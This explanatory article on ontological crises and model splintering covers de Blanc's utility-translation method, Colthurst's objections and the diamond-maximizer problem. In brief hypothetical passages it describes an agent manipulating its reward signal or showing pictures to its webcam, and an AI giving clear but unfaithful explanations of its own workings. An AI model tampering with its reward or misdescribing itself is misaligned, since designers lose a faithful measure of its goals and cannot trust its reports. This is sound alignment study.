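# Model splintering and ontological crisis: two ways a change of world model can unsettle an agent's values

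## Why can a better picture of the world leave an agent unsure what it wants?

Ontological crisis and model splintering are terms from artificial intelligence research for what can happen to an agent's goals when its understanding of the world changes. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, Peter de Blanc (2011) counts any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal as an agent. The goal usually refers to things in the picture of the world that the agent, or its designer, had at the start. If the agent later adopts a more accurate picture, a term in the goal may turn out to refer to nothing, or to cover several different things. The agent may then have no way to tell which outcomes it should prefer, even though it knows more than before and nobody has changed its goal.

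People face this problem too. LessWrong's *Ontological Crisis*, a reference page on a web forum that hosted much of the early discussion, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Many of the believer's aims came from a particular view of life and look obsolete or even meaningless without it. The person must then rebuild preferences that fit the new view. People mostly manage this without a method they could write down, but the designer of an artificial agent would like to know in advance how the agent will rebuild its preferences.

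### World models and goals

A *world model* is the set of states, objects and features an agent uses to describe and predict the world. De Blanc and others also call it an *ontology*. A *feature* is anything about a situation that can vary, such as the colour of a car or the pressure of a gas. A *state* is one way the whole modelled situation can be.

The changing definition of death is a good everyday example. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, point out that before the twentieth century death meant that the heart had stopped. Suppose a designer with this definition builds a machine to prevent deaths. The machine's world model describes each person by a few features: whether the heart beats, whether the person responds, and whether the brain has begun to decay. The model also contains regularities that connect these features. When a heart stops, the person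 never responds again and the brain decays.

The designer must now give the machine a goal, using a *reward function*, a rule that assigns each state a number, with higher numbers for states the agent should prefer. A simple rule would subtract one point for every heart that stops. A heartbeat is easy to check, and in the old world the rule loses nothing by leaving out the brain and the person's responses, because those features accompany a heartbeat.

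Surgeons then learned to stop a heart and start it again, and a patient whose heart had stopped could be up and about the next day. A machine that still defined death as a stopped heart would count every such operation as a death, and Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that arrests heart transplant surgeons. People instead changed the concept, generally defining death as brain death and keeping "clinical death" for a stopped heart. If doctors ever learn to reconstruct brains, the definition will have to change again.

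In de Blanc's own example, an agent that models the world with classical physics must keep a region of space, such as a room, at a set temperature. De Blanc gives the agent a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state in the agent's ontology, as the reward function above does. (Decision theorists tend to use the term "utility", while Stuart Armstrong, the researcher behind the idea of model splintering, uses "reward".) In classical physics the movement of atoms determines the temperature, so the designer can write the goal in terms of atoms. The function calculates the temperature from the motion of the atoms in the room and gives a higher number the closer the result is to the target, and each of these steps is well defined in the agent's model.

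If the agent then switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not refer to atoms at all, because in quantum physics they are neither sharply defined nor fundamental. The agent's utility depended on the temperature, which depended on the atoms. If the new ontology leaves atoms out, the utility function assigns no number to any of the states the agent predicts, even though the agent can now predict the room better than before.

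Quantum theory has a good notion of temperature. In episode 18 of the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong mentions the modern definition, the derivative of energy with respect to entropy (roughly, how much energy a system must take in for a given increase in its disorder). But the designer of the classical agent did not write that definition into the utility function, so somebody has to supply it, or the agent needs a procedure for finding it. De Blanc's complaint is that no well-defined procedure of this kind exists.

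### Why not keep the first model?

An obvious precaution would be to forbid the agent to change its model. The goal would then keep its meaning, at least on paper.

An agent acts on its beliefs as well as its goals, so a poor model makes a well-meant goal dangerous. The mathematician Lionel Levine illustrates this in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) with a drone that delivers pizza. Its goal is friendly, but if its map labels a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic. Nobody would want the drone to keep that map just to keep its goal stable.

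De Blanc also points out that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. He adds that programmers have to understand an ontology to assign utilities by hand. They can usually understand one they designed, but may well be unable to understand one the agent has learned from experience. So the models that make goals easiest for people to write are likely to be fairly simple, and a capable agent has good reason to outgrow a simple model. De Blanc therefore considers an agent that begins with an ontology its programmers understand and later upgrades or replaces it.

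Even if the agent's model were frozen, the world would still change. The machine that equates death with a stopped heart goes wrong because it learns nothing while medicine advances.

A more promising compromise is to let the agent predict with the new model and judge outcomes with the old one. But this brings back the original difficulty, because the agent's predictions are states of the new model and the old utility function accepts only states of the old one. The agent therefore needs a way to convert new states into old ones, and de Blanc's method is an attempt to construct it.

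De Blanc considers and rejects one more way out, which is to define the goal entirely over the agent's inputs. These signals from its sensors stay the same kind of thing whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. AIXI, a theoretical design for a universal agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way, always trying to maximise the values that arrive in its reward channel. A household thermostat, which Levine places at the low end of a scale of agency that runs up through chess engines, has roughly the same sort of goal. It responds to its sensor, and no discovery in physics will affect it. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the thermostat will leave the heating off while the room freezes. De Blanc's objection is similar. Designers care about changes in the world outside the agent, any reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and a clever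 agent may seek to manipulate the signal. He would rather have the utility function refer to the world directly, and accept that the agent's idea of the world will change.

Armstrong says a gain in capability can be thought of as a change, presumably an improvement, in the agent's world model. He told AXRP that if the model changes while the goals keep their original naive definitions, the result will "go hideously wrong".

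### Two accounts of what goes wrong

In an *ontological crisis*, an agent has a goal that refers to one model of the world but now believes another. De Blanc reduces the situation to two ontologies, an old one and a new one. The agent has concluded that the new ontology describes its environment more accurately, but its utility function assigns values only to states of the old one. Until the agent resolves this, it cannot plan towards its goal, because planning requires comparing outcomes and it has no values for the outcomes it now expects. It must translate the old goal by finding, for each state it now believes possible, the value that goal would have given it.

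*Model splintering* starts from a different observation. According to *Reward splintering for AI design*, most descriptive labels stand for collections of correlated features rather than anything fundamental. "Happiness" covers a feeling of well-being, a tendency to smile, certain chemicals in the brain and a readiness to report being happy in a survey. As long as these occur together, it hardly matters which of them a goal mentions. When they stop occurring together, the label fits less well, and a goal that uses it has several possible meanings that used to agree.

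The post gives the example of an AI that interacts with people one at a time. After each interaction, the person clicks a button to report being happy or disappointed, and the AI gets a reward of 1 for a happy click and 0 otherwise. The AI then starts tracking each person's initial mood, which improves its predictions but doesn't change its goal. Next it starts tracking smiles, and finds in its records that they coincide almost perfectly with happy clicks. The reward could now be read as being for happy clicks or for smiles, but this causes no practical problem while pursuing one also achieves the other. The reward splinters only once the AI meets situations where the two diverge, such as when a smiling person leaves without clicking a button or a bored one clicks at random. The old records fit both readings about equally well, so the AI cannot tell from them which one the designers meant.

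The two agents seem to have different problems. The classical thermostat-keeper's goal has no defined value in the new model, while the survey AI's goal has more than one, so the AI could act confidently on the wrong reading without any breakdown in its planning. The same is true of the death-preventing machine, which never notices that anything has happened. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2025) describes a similar ambiguity in "transparency". Once an AI can produce clear explanations that misdescribe its own workings, the word can mean either a clear explanation or a faithful one.

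Yet the line between the two accounts is less firm than the definitions suggest, and temperature gives a reason to doubt it. In de Blanc's account, atoms disappear from the agent's model, which leaves the goal undefined. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong says the old idea of hot and cold days has two direct successors, the physical quantity and the way heat feels to a person, which is a matter for neuroscience. A damp room and a dry one can have the same temperature and feel quite different. If the designer wanted the people in the room to be comfortable, the agent has to know which successor to follow, and its problem looks much more like splintering than like a missing definition.

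### How the terms arose

The idea of an ontological crisis came before that of model splintering. De Blanc wrote his paper at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, an early organisation for research on the risks of advanced AI, and he credits conversations in 2009 with Roko Mijic. He presented his method as ad hoc and said he meant to start work on the subject, not settle it. A link to the paper appeared on LessWrong on 21 May 2011. Armstrong published an informal typology of such crises on 13 October that year, and Wei Dai published an essay on ontological crises in humans on 18 December 2012.

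Armstrong returned to the subject on 13 January 2016 in a short note, asking in its title whether an ontological crisis is the same as "out of environment behaviour", in which an AI misbehaves in surroundings unlike those it was trained in. The term "model splintering" came in 2020. *Concept extrapolation key posts*, a guide to the later work, identifies Armstrong's *Model splintering: moving from one imperfect model to another* as the original post. According to the guide, the post shows that splintering is a problem for almost all methods of *alignment*, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values.

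The term *model splintering* at first covered several ideas. In a later post, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman distinguished four. *Model splintering* occurs when features and concepts that are valid in one world model break down in the move to another. *Value splintering*, or *reward splintering*, occurs when this breakdown makes a value function, reward function, goal or preference invalid. The other two are remedies. *Concept extrapolation* carries a feature or concept over from one world model to another, and *value extrapolation* is the special case in which the concept is a value or a goal. In the example of death, the concept splinters when hearts can stop and restart, and the machine's reward splinters because it depends on that concept. Redefining death as brain death is a concept extrapolation, and for a machine whose purpose is to prevent deaths it is also a value extrapolation.

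Researchers still use the term "splintering" a little loosely. Armstrong and Gorman define it by a change of model, whereas Franklin and colleagues, who include both of them, described it in 2023 as a change in the environment that makes old definitions invalid. The two often happen together. For example, when surgeons changed what could happen to a human body, anyone who heard about it had to change their model.

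The definitions leave open whether the size of the change matters. Armstrong told AXRP that all such changes lie "on a continuum". At one end, somebody paints a car a new colour, and it is trivially still a car. At the other end, an agent replaces its whole ontology, and it may be quite unclear what should become of its old concepts. If he is right, a revolution in physics differs from repainting a car only in degree, and an agent that can handle each small revision of its model might handle a large one the same way. But a refined model generally keeps the things the agent cared about and describes them in more detail, while a replacement may not contain them at all. Small improvements and wholesale replacement may therefore threaten an agent's values in different ways, and skill at handling the first may not help with the second.

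## How is a utility function translated into a new model?

De Blanc keeps the old utility function unchanged. He matches each new state with the old state or states it most resembles and gives it their utility. The main task is to define "resembles" precisely, which he does for one simple class of models.

### Finite state models

In a *finite state model*, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, which the agent never observes directly. At each time step the agent acts, the world changes state or stays in the same one, and the agent senses something. The resulting state depends only on the action and the previous state, and what the agent senses depends only on the resulting state, though chance may affect both.

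De Blanc calls the possible actions *motor symbols* and the possible sensations *sensor symbols*, and he assumes that these two lists, or alphabets, never change. They belong to the agent's body, and a robot that revises its model of physics still has the same wheels and camera. The method depends heavily on this assumption. An old model and a new one may have no state in common, but both have to predict the same sensor symbols from the same motor symbols, so their predictions can always be compared.

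Two kinds of matrix describe such a model completely. Each action x has a *transition matrix* Tˣ (the x is a label, not a power). Each column of Tˣ corresponds to a current state and lists the probability of each possible next state. The single *output matrix* A also has a column for each state, which lists the probability of each sensor symbol in that state. A model with n states, m actions and s sensor symbols has m transition matrices of size n × n and one output matrix of size s × n. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 marks the new one.

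### The translation map

De Blanc's translation map, φ (phi), runs from the new model back to the old one, where the utility function U applies. To value a new state, the agent uses φ to find the corresponding old state and then applies U to it. The new utility function is therefore U ∘ φ, or "U composed with φ".

A new state need not correspond to exactly one old state. De Blanc therefore makes φ a *stochastic* function, which gives each new state a probability distribution over the old ones. If the old model has n₀ states and the new one n₁, φ is a matrix with n₀ rows and n₁ columns. He doesn't spell out how to compose a utility function with a distribution, but the natural reading is an average:

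U′(y) = Σₓ φ(x | y) · U(x)

Here y is a new state, the sum runs over the old states x, and φ(x | y) is the probability of x in the column for y. If the column for a new state gives probability 0.7 to an old state worth 10 and 0.3 to an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 7.

Because this translation averages old utilities, it cannot give a new state a utility above the highest of them or below the lowest. If the new model contains something far better than anything the agent had known to be possible, its translated utility can be no higher than that of the best state in the old model.

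De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that the names or numbers of the states make no difference.
2. If the two models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism. (An *isomorphism* is a one-to-one matching of states that preserves all the transitions and outputs. Two models that differ only in how somebody numbered their states are isomorphic.)
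3. If the two models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

He admits that the second may seem irrelevant, because an agent has no reason to switch to a model isomorphic to the one it has. He keeps it as a special case of the third, which he thinks will apply in practice. Both models describe the same reality, so he expects each to resemble that reality and therefore the other model. This is plausible for a corrected map of a building but less so in general, since two models can resemble reality in different respects and have little in common.

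### What makes one map better than another

The third requirement calls for a measure of how close a map is to being an isomorphism. De Blanc builds his measure from existing ideas, bisimulation and the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

*Bisimulation* comes from theoretical computer science. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024), in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*, trace it to 1980s work on concurrent processes and on proving that computer systems behave correctly. Two systems are bisimilar if each can match every move of the other, so someone who could only press their buttons and read their displays could not tell them apart.

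De Blanc wants each model to simulate the other in this way, with φ translating new states into old ones and a second map translating old states into new ones. He calls the second map φ⁻¹, though it may not be a true inverse. To predict what action x will do in the new model using the old one, the agent starts with a new state, translates it with φ, looks up the effect of x in the old model, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. Written as a matrix product, read from right to left, this is φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ, which should be close to T₁ˣ, the new model's own prediction. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.

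The models' predictions of what the agent will sense must also agree. Both models use the same sensor symbols, so we only need to translate the state and read off the output. A₀φ should therefore be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ should be close to A₀.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* supplies the meaning of "close". It measures how badly one probability distribution Q approximates another distribution P:

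D(P ‖ Q) = Σᵢ P(i) · log( P(i) / Q(i) )

This is the average extra surprise for someone who expects Q when events really follow P. It is zero when the two are the same. If someone expects a fair coin to land heads 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.51, using natural logarithms. It falls to about 0.37 if they expect a fair coin and the real chance of heads is 90%, so the order of the two distributions matters. De Blanc always treats the columns of T and A as the true distributions and the translated versions as approximations. He doesn't explain why he chose this measure over others. The divergence becomes infinite if the approximation gives zero probability to something that can happen.

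To compare two matrices, he adds up the divergences of their columns. The best pair of maps is then the pair that minimises the total

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where the sums run over all the actions.

The output terms above follow de Blanc's prose rather than his printed formula, which has φ⁻¹A₀φ in place of A₀φ and φA₁φ⁻¹ in place of A₁φ⁻¹. The printed products are generally undefined because the matrix sizes don't match. In his own example, φ⁻¹ has four columns, one for each old state, but A₀ has three rows, one for each sensor symbol. The extra factors look like a carry-over from the transition terms, where translation at both ends is correct.

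The total does not include the utility function U. De Blanc chooses φ entirely by how well the models predict each other, and applies U only afterwards. This keeps the agent from picking a translation because it likes the result, but it also means the method ignores some distinctions that the agent may care about. If swapping two old states would change none of the old model's matrices, then swapping them in φ cannot change the total, even if the agent values one and wants to avoid the other.

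### From four cells to five

De Blanc tries the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent believes the corridor has four cells in a row. It can move left or right, and if it tries to walk into an end wall it stays where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is 1 for cell 4 and 0 for cells 1, 2 and 3.

The old model has four states, two actions and three sensor symbols. In the transition matrix for "right", each cell's column has a single 1, which is in row 2 for cell 1, row 3 for cell 2, and row 4 for cells 3 and 4. In the output matrix, the columns for cells 2 and 3 are identical because the agent sees the same thing in both.

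Then the agent discovers that the corridor has five cells. The new matrices follow the same pattern with one more cell in the middle, so three cells now look alike. De Blanc thinks the right end is still the most plausible goal. With some stretching, one could argue for the fourth cell from the left, because the old goal was also fourth from the left. He would find any other answer counterintuitive.

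The two models are not bisimilar. If the agent starts at the left end and moves right three times, the old model predicts that it will see the right end, and the new model predicts that it will not. No pair of maps can reduce the total error to zero, so the task is to find the pair that minimizes it.

De Blanc's program searched by *hill-climbing*. It started with random numbers in both maps and improved them step by step until it could find no further improvement nearby. Such a search can stop at a *local optimum*, a solution that is better than everything close to it but perhaps not the best overall. The program found several of these, and de Blanc reports the best result of 10 runs. The resulting map φ follows, with the translated utility in the last row.

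| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The right end of the new corridor corresponds to the right end of the old one and gets the same utility, 1. Every other cell gets 0, so the agent walks to the right end, as de Blanc hoped.

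The ends match largely because of the sensors. If φ sent new cell 5 to old cell 3, the old model would predict with certainty that the agent sees neither end, when in fact it sees the right one, so the divergence would be infinite. The fixed alphabets also keep φ from reversing the corridor. A map that sent the new right end to the old left end would preserve the corridor's shape just as well, and only the shared meaning of "left" and "right" counts against it.

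The middle cell splits almost evenly between old cells 2 and 3 because it has no exact counterpart. It is two steps from either end, while old cell 2 is two steps from the right end but only one from the left, and old cell 3 is the reverse. The split makes no difference for this goal, since both old cells were worth 0, but a goal of standing in old cell 2 would have given the middle cell a utility of about one half.

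In the other direction, φ⁻¹ maps each end cell to the matching end cell. It maps old cell 2 to new cell 2 with probability 0.715, to new cell 3 with probability 0.270, and to new cell 1 with probability 0.014. It maps old cell 3 to new cell 4 with probability 0.715, to new cell 3 with probability 0.283, and to new cell 1 with probability 0.001.

Suppose, for example, that the agent is in new cell 3 and moves right, which will take it to new cell 4. The map φ translates new cell 3 into old cells 2 and 3, about half each. In the old model, a step to the right then leads to old cells 3 and 4, again about half each. Translating back with φ⁻¹ gives a probability of about 0.50 for new cell 5, 0.14 for new cell 3 and only 0.36 for new cell 4, the correct answer, so this column adds about 1.02 to the total. Even with the best map that the program found, the old model predicts movement in the middle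 of the corridor poorly. The agent doesn't need those predictions, because it predicts with the new model and uses the old one only for its values.

De Blanc also multiplies the two maps together, in each order, to see how much information survives a round trip between the models. If nothing were lost, each product would be an identity matrix, with 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. He describes both products as close to this, and the diagonal entries for the trip from the old model to the new and back, which are 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1, support him. However, one off-diagonal entry is wrong. It gives old cell 3 a probability of 0.137 of returning as old cell 1, which makes the column add up to 1.136 when it should add up to 1. Multiplying the printed maps gives 0.001 for that entry, which corrects the total.

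The trip from the new model to the old and back is less faithful than he suggests. Its diagonal is 1, 0.715, 0.276, 0.715 and 1. An agent that began in the middle cell would return to it only about 28% of the time, and would land in each neighbouring cell about 36% of the time. Some loss is unavoidable when five states have to pass through four. The example is a fairly easy test because this loss does no harm here: everything the goal depends on happens at an end of the corridor, where the agent can sense exactly where it is.

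### Does the agent have to construct the map?

Thomas Colthurst raised two objections to the method in 2013 and reposted them on LessWrong on 31 October 2018 as *Thoughts on "Ontological Crises"*. The smaller objection is that an agent seldom needs to construct φ, because the evidence that persuades it to adopt a new model will nearly always suggest how that model corresponds to the old one.

His example is special relativity. In classical physics one object can move relative to another at any speed, but in relativity only at speeds up to that of light, c. The theory also included a rule for combining speeds, so physicists did not have to guess from the new range alone which new speed matched which old one. If a train moves at speed u and a passenger walks forward along it at speed v, the classical total is u + v and the relativistic total is (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). When both speeds are small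 compared with c, the two formulas give almost the same answer, so a physicist can see where the old idea still applies.

The corridor example supports his point. The agent presumably found the fifth cell by walking from one end to the other and counting an extra step. If so, it saw the right end when it got there and doesn't need hill-climbing to recognise it.

The objection has less force against the use that de Blanc had in mind. In practice, he says, an agent might hold a probability distribution over many models, perhaps members of one family that the programmer has described with a few adjustable numbers. The programmer would write the utility function for one of these models, and a program would translate it into all the others before the agent was switched on and could gather any evidence to supply the maps. A corridor agent might start out unsure whether there were four cells or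 forty, and it would need a goal for each case from the start. Colthurst describes a scientist who changes her mind, whereas de Blanc's engineer needs a translation procedure because he has to prepare for every theory the machine might come to hold.

### The staircase

Colthurst's larger objection is to the step after φ, and it applies even if the agent has exactly the right map. The function U ∘ φ gives every new state a number, but he doubts that those numbers match what the agent wants.

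Colthurst imagines a world that is a line. The old model divides it into ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, with utility U(x) = x, so the agent wants to get as far along the line as it can. The new model has 100 positions, numbered 0 to 99. The obvious map from new positions to old ones drops the last digit, so new positions 80 to 89 all correspond to old position 8. Composing U with this map gives all ten positions in a block the same utility. Positions 80 to 89 have utility 8, and positions 90 to 99 have utility 9. A graph of the new utility function looks like a staircase, and he compares it to *aliasing*, the effect that gives a slanting line jagged edges on a coarse screen.

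The steps can change what the agent does. Suppose that each move of one position subtracts 0.05 from its utility. From position 85 it will move to position 90, losing 0.25 on the way, because the utility of its position rises from 8 to 9. It will stop there, because nine more moves would lose 0.45 and gain nothing. If the utility rose by 0.1 with every position, each move would gain more than it lost, and the agent would continue to 99. The original goal was to get as far along as possible, so stopping at 90 looks like a mistake, caused entirely by the coarseness of the old model.

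Colthurst's remedy is to treat the old utilities as averages. The designer chooses a *prior* over utility functions, a rule that assigns a plausibility to each possible function in advance. The agent then adopts the most plausible function U′ on the new model that preserves the old utilities as averages. For every old state x, the average of U′(y) over all the new states y that correspond to x must equal U(x). The prior determines how utility varies among the new states that correspond to the same old state.

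If the prior favours smooth functions, the staircase becomes a slope. Colthurst suggests U′(y) = y/10. Strictly, this breaks his own condition, because its average over positions 10 to 19 is 1.45 and should be 1. Subtracting 0.45 from every utility fixes this without changing behaviour, since it lowers every option equally. Position 99 then has a utility of 9.45, which is higher than any in the old model, so U ∘ φ could never produce it.

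The prior now carries much of the weight, and Colthurst says so. He calls its contents *meta-preferences*, preferences about what one's preferences should be like, and suggests three:

- Smoothness: if the agent's actions easily take it from one state to another, the two should have similar utilities.
- Symmetry: if a rearrangement of the states leaves the effects of all the actions unchanged, it should leave the utilities unchanged too.
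- Simplicity: a utility function that a short, fast computer program can calculate should count as more plausible.

None of these follows from the old goal. Suppose the agent had wanted only to be in old position 9, as someone might want to be in a particular room, and had valued every other position at 0. The staircase would then be correct, because the last ten new positions are all inside the room. Strongly favoring smoothness would make the agent prefer the far wall to the doorway, though its designer never gave it a reason to. The condition on averages is also a choice, because it gives a new state that the agent will hardly ever enter the same weight as one it enters all the time.

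Colthurst accepts that somebody has to make such choices. He considers a robot cautious enough to prefer a guaranteed amount of some resource to a 50% chance of twice as much. If it later discovers a second resource, its old utility function doesn't make it equally cautious about that one. Unless the robot learns how far one resource can replace the other, only its meta-preferences can settle the matter, and he sees no predetermined right answer. He concludes that the robot's designer must supply good meta-preferences as well as a good utility function.

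A commenter on the post replied that the staircase comes from a misreading, because De Blanc's φ is stochastic. U′ is therefore an average over old states, which can change gradually between new states even though the old states are coarse. The method does allow this. On the line, φ could send new position 16 to old position 1 with probability 6/11 and to old position 2 with probability 5/11, for a utility of 16/11, or about 1.45. If φ treats every position this way, utility rises evenly from 0 at position 0 to 9 at position 99. De Blanc's own result for the corridor has a little of this smoothing. If the old cells had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, the new ones would be worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3.

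But de Blanc's criterion chooses φ for the accuracy of its predictions, and a smooth map doesn't always predict best. Suppose one push of the robot's motor carries it across one old position and therefore across ten new ones. The map that drops the last digit then lets the new model reproduce every movement in the old model without error. Blurring the boundaries between blocks would introduce errors, so the criterion seems to produce the staircase again. In the corridor, by contrast, a single step crosses one cell in both models, and the lengths don't match. Whether the utility function comes out smooth therefore depends on how the agent moves, which has no obvious connection with what it values. The reply shows that a stochastic map can give a smooth utility function, but Colthurst's complaint still applies whenever the best-scoring map is sharp.

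### How far the method reaches

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and defines it only for finite state models. He acknowledges that it doesn't cover cases where the agent's sensors or motors change, where one model works in seconds and the other in hours, or where the states form a continuum. The last limit would already exclude his own introductory example of classical and quantum physics. He also works out the method for only two models, although he expects a practical agent to need many.

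He also says that the method is not computationally tractable for large models. In the corridor example, the two maps contain 40 numbers in total. A model that describes the world by 20 yes-or-no features has about a million states, and a map between two such models has about a trillion entries. Each step of the search would have to adjust some of these entries and recalculate the predictions for every action, and the search might still end at a poor local optimum.

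Later work by Calo and colleagues deals with a related calculation, that of *bisimulation metrics*, which measure how far two systems are from being bisimilar. Two states are far apart if their labels differ, or if their successors are far apart even under the best possible matching. Differences further in the future count for less. Machine learning researchers had used these metrics for years to group similar states together, but mostly had to approximate them roughly. Calo and colleagues proved that the metrics are the same as certain distances from *optimal transport*, the study of the most efficient way to turn one distribution into another. This gave them a significantly faster algorithm than the best earlier ones.

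As it stands, their result doesn't solve de Blanc's problem. It applies to systems in which no agent chooses actions, and it still requires a list of all the states. In machine learning, each state is often labeled with its reward, but an agent in an ontological crisis doesn't yet have rewards for the new states. It would have to use its sensor readings as labels, much as de Blanc does.

De Blanc's search always returns a map, however badly the two models fit together. A large remaining error is a warning, but he sets no threshold above which the agent should distrust the translation. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) study when a translation is sure to exist. They consider two agents that have learned different models of the same environment, each with its own *latent variables*, the hidden quantities that a model uses to explain what the agent observes. They give conditions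 under which one agent can guarantee that its latent variables are a function of the other's, and the guarantee holds approximately when a model meets the conditions only approximately. A designer could then try to state a goal in terms that will carry over to models nobody has thought of yet, rather than rescue it afterwards.

The guarantee requires the two agents to make the same predictions about what they observe. An agent in an ontological crisis has usually changed its model because the old one predicted worse. Even the two corridor models disagree about what the agent will see after three steps to the right, so the theorem wouldn't cover them directly.

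De Blanc closes with a suggestion that would make translation, and therefore the map, unnecessary. His method separates the agent's uncertainty about which model is correct from its uncertainty about which state the world is in. A designer could instead merge the two into one large model that includes every possibility, assign utilities to only some of its states, and leave the agent to generalise to the rest. The agent would need a rule for extending utilities from the rated states to the unrated ones, but de Blanc doesn't propose one. Colthurst's meta-preferences are a candidate for this rule, though he gives only examples of what they might contain.

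## What happens when the things an agent values are missing from the new model?

When the corridor agent discovered a fifth cell, its new model still consisted of cells, and one of them was still the right end. But a better theory may contain nothing of the kind that the goal mentions. Eliezer Yudkowsky described a test case, *Diamond maximizer*, in April 2015 on Arbital, a website he had started for discussing AI safety. The task is to specify a program that would create about as much diamond as physics allows, given as much computing power as it needs.

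### Why diamond?

Diamond is easy to define. The amount of diamond in the universe is the number of carbon atoms that share electrons with exactly four other carbon atoms. This definition excludes graphite, which is also pure carbon, because each of its atoms has only three carbon neighbours. It also excludes methane, because the carbon atom's four neighbours are all hydrogen. Yudkowsky chose diamond partly because it has a test like this and human happiness does not. If nobody can write the program even for diamond, the complexity of human values cannot be the only obstacle to giving an AI the right goal.

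The full definition is stricter. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, however many neutrons it has, so carbon-14 counts. Each carbon atom adds utility for as long as it is bound to four other carbon atoms, and the utility of a whole history of the universe is the total over all carbon atoms. The definition measures time in a way that all observers agree on in relativity. It lets the reader choose what "bound" means, as long as whatever scores highest is still something we would call diamond.

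The problem still includes some difficulties that have little to do with diamond, such as how a program should reason about damage to the computer it runs on. Arbital therefore also gives a simpler version, in which nothing can interfere with the computer and the universe contains no similar agents. This leaves mainly the *ontology identification problem*, which is how to link a utility function to a model of the world when nobody knows in advance what the model will look like.

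Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* distinguishes two obstacles. The first is an *unknown substrate*, in which the designer doesn't know what diamonds are ultimately made of. Carbon atoms have six protons, and protons consist of quarks, but something undiscovered might underlie quarks. The second is an *unknown representation*, in which the designer can't find diamonds in the agent's model, even if they know exactly what a diamond is.

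AIXI, the theoretical agent that maximises its reward signal, shows how bad the second obstacle can be. Its models of the world are computer programs, and it considers every program that could predict its inputs. If it has a webcam, its programmers can read a model's output as predicted pixels, but they don't know what the rest of the program represents. One program might predict the pixels by simulating a universe in which a superintelligent civilisation works them out. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to decode that universe, find the civilisation and read its thoughts, which would only help if the civilisation had already worked out how much diamond there was. Rewarding the agent for pictures of diamonds would be much simpler, but then it could just show pictures to the webcam.

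In practice, an agent would probably meet the second obstacle first, because it is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers new physics.

### An agent that believes only in atoms

Arbital studies the first obstacle alone by assuming the second away. Suppose programmers in about 1900 know about atoms but not nuclei. They build an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms and describes them in a fixed format. Each carbon atom appears as an object of type 6, followed by a list of the atoms bound to it. The utility function counts the type-6 objects whose lists contain exactly four other type-6 objects.

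This agent, *AIXI-atomic*, works as follows:

1. It gives every possible universe of classical atoms a prior probability.
2. It uses a fixed rule to connect each universe to its own sensors and motors. For example, the rule converts simulated light falling on the webcam into predicted pixels.
3. It compares these predictions with what it actually senses and updates the probabilities.
4. For each available action, it calculates how much diamond each universe would contain over some period, and averages the results according to the probabilities.
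5. It takes the action with the highest average.

The set-up needs two extra assumptions. Classical physics cannot explain even the glow of a hot object, since it predicts unlimited energy at short wavelengths, so we have to suppose that the programmers adjusted the rules until they matched everything anyone had observed at the time. We also have to suppose that each simulated universe contains only one such computer, so that the agent knows where it is in that universe.

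The agent then sees the results of nuclear experiments, in which one element turns into another. A physicist would conclude that atoms have parts, but AIXI-atomic cannot, because none of the universes it considers contains such atoms. It has to find a universe of classical atoms in which its webcam would show these results. It could add an exception to the laws for every surprising experiment, but the list would keep growing. A simpler hypothesis is that the universe contains an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, which simulates nuclear and quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

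This hypothesis seems silly to us, but it can predict the experiments as well as our physics does. The agent therefore adopts it and tries to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Under this hypothesis, a diamond in a jeweller's window is only a pattern in the giant computer's memory, so it doesn't count. Arbital leaves open what the agent would do, but the agent would have no reason to make the kind of diamond its programmers wanted unless doing so happened to affect the imagined universe outside.

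### Why disbelief and indifference lead to the same actions

The programmers might try to fix this by letting the agent consider universes made of quarks as well. But if the utility function still returns zero for any universe without type-6 objects, the agent will behave exactly as before.

To see why, let V(a) be the amount of diamond that the agent expects from action a if the universe is made of fundamental atoms. An agent that gives quark universes zero probability simply chooses the action with the highest V(a). Now take a second agent that gives quark universes a probability q, but assigns the same utility c to everything that could happen in them. Its expected utility for action a is

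(1 − q) · V(a) + q · c

No action can change what the universe is made of, so the last term is the same for every action and has no effect on the choice. The first term multiplies every V(a) by the same positive number, which leaves their order unchanged. Both agents therefore choose the same action.

Suppose V is 5 for one action and 3 for another, c is 0, and the second agent is 99.9% sure that the universe is made of quarks. Its expected utilities are then 0.005 and 0.003, so, like the first agent, it prefers the first action. More evidence for quarks will make both numbers smaller without changing their order. The agent would stop caring which action it took only if q reached exactly 1.

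The second agent believes the right physics, but everything it does is aimed at the one-in-a-thousand chance that this physics is wrong. Arbital describes such an agent as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. Learning the truth about matter doesn't help unless the utility function also ranks the states of the new universe.

### Utility rebinding

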